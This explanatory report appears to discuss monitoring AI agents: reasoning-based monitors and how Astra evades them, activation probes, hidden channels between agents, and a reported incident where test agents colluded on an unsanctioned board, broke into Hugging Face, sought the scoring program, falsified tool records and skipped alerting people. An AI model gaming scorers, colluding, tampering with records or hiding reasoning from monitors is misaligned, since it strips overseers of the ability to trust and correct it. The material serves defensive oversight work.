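The system card attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much as Sol. It remained in a test where health questions came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. If an agent approved an order out of habit and noted that the order matched, the log would look much the same.

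Some results were better with Astra than with Sol. Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the opinion more often, and the monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra on average across all the tests. However, one of the gains came from Astra hiding a violation less skilfully, though it was no less intent on hiding it. The monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

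OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning text by giving it a problem and an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are better, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't easily disguise its reasoning either. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

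OpenAI has not established the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and quite confident that the change in architecture is not responsible. Astra's control still grew during training. If OpenAI is right, developers can't preserve monitorability just by leaving the reasoning text out of the grading.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, since fewer tasks now require written reasoning. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off, but Astra sometimes writes almost no reasoning even without one.

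The necessity argument still holds for harder tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and they do not show how often Astra would try this unprompted.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers can't yet base a robust safety case on reading a model's reasoning. They would also need to show what the model can do without written reasoning, and doing so has become harder since Astra.

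### Reading the activations

An activation probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are activations at one point in the model. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. To detect habitual approvals, the company would record A's activations in cases where A compared the documents and in cases where it relied on habit, then find the weights that best separate the two groups.

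The probe doesn't use written reasoning, so it could work even when A writes nothing. It also takes very little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. But the company has to learn which training cases were habitual from another source, such as reruns with altered orders. The probe extends the results of those reruns to new payments and can repeat their errors.

The probe may also learn the wrong pattern. If all the habitual approvals in the training data involve three long-standing suppliers, it may learn to detect those suppliers instead of habitual approval. It would then flag a careful approval for one of them and miss a habitual approval for a different supplier. The company should test the probe on suppliers that were not in the training data.

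A probe that passes this test still shows only that the information is present in the model. A's activations may reflect that a supplier is familiar even when familiarity has no effect on the decision. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations along the pattern the probe found and run the rest of the model. If A then starts to reject mismatched orders from regular suppliers, the pattern probably contributes to A's habit of approving them, though the change may have disturbed other things too.

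Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a model compute and how they produce an answer. They could in principle distinguish a model that compares totals exactly from one that ignores the cents, even before a case arises where the two would decide differently. But an explanation of one mechanism may leave out others that lead to the same decision.

Activation monitoring is not yet a ready replacement for reading the reasoning. OpenAI is investigating it among other alternatives, but says it is uncertain whether this work will preserve confidence in its monitoring. Most deployers could not use it anyway, because they access the model through an interface that does not return activations. A company that runs open-weight models can build its own probes, but it needs a separate probe for each model if A and B use different ones, and it has to retest the probes after every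 model update.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they could reconstruct of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

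The logs included over 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their raw reasoning. The messages showed the extent of the cooperation. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

The investigators inferred motives mainly from the agents' reasoning. They had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It classified 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the program that would score their test, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. The investigators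 could not have learned from the messages alone what the agents considered but did not do.

The agents also seemed to assume that the scoring program would not read their reasoning. They looked for ways to alter the record of their actions but not their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. The reasoning is somewhat better evidence as a result, since the agents had less cause to write it for an audience. Future models' reasoning could be much less candid if they expect someone to read it.

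Other conclusions are less certain:

- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect, and their search missed at least one case they already knew about.
- At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. With looser criteria, earlier estimates came to around 50%.
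- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end early. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.
- They could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. The reviewing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent did not say explicitly that a misleading description was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

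People can misread such records too. The investigators at first took a recurring word in the messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The investigation took six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The payments company's traces are far shorter, but if it also uses a model to read them, it should have people check a sample of the originals.

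The logs also could not show how the behaviour arose in training, which the investigation did not cover. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Channels that the log does not cover

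The agents also communicated outside the main message board. They had used an earlier board, and some exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues judged that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but they could estimate this only because the transcripts mentioned the channels.

In the payments example, suppose A and B can both edit a notes field in the supplier record, and the log covers changes to the bank account but not to the notes. A writes "confirmed by phone" in the field. B reads this and approves the payment without checking further. The log shows two approvals and no message between the agents, so the approvals look independent.

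This affects every conclusion that relies on B's approval. In the earlier calculation, two independent scores of 0.99 meant that about 2 in 1,000 such payments were wrong. If B merely follows A's note, 10 in 1,000 are wrong. An explanation check may also test the wrong evidence, because nobody knows that B read the note. An investigator could then blame B's prompt for an error that came from A.

To look for unlogged channels between the agents, the company can list every place that one agent can write to and the other can read, including file names, temporary storage and error messages, then log or close each one. It can also run the pair in a test copy of the system and put a distinctive false detail, such as an invented reference number, only in agent A's context. If the number appears in agent B's work but not in any logged handoff, there is another channel. The number's absence from B's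 work would not rule one out, because A may have had no reason to pass it on.

Tracing messages back to their senders tests whether transcripts are missing from the log. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from, which let them estimate how many transcripts were missing. If the payments company traced every message in a random sample of 100 from one channel, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the messages on that channel lacked a sender in the log. The result would not apply to any channel the company had not found.

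### How much a log without alarms proves

Suppose a problem occurs in a share p of all runs. A monitor detects a share d of these problems and raises a false alarm in a share f of the other runs. When there is no alarm, the probability of a problem is

P(problem | no alarm) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 1% of runs have a problem and the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of the rest, a monitor that detects 80% of problems leaves about a 0.2% chance that a run without an alarm has one. With a monitor that detects only 20%, the chance is about 0.8%, so a run without an alarm is hardly safer than the average run. If the problem occurs in a channel that isn't logged, the detection rate may be close to zero.

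The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation, and judged their behaviour from their stated reasoning. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but its reasoning is also less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's (both rates are invented), the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

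Tests of the models' actions provide some independent support for OpenAI's conclusion. When a task ran into a barrier such as an access warning, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found even higher rates in its own tests. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

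The payments company can estimate d for wrong accounts and altered amounts by inserting them as seeded faults. Estimating d for hidden intentions is much harder. OpenAI's sabotage tests instruct a model to misbehave, so they measure how well the monitor catches a model following that instruction. A model that misbehaved without being told to might leave different traces.
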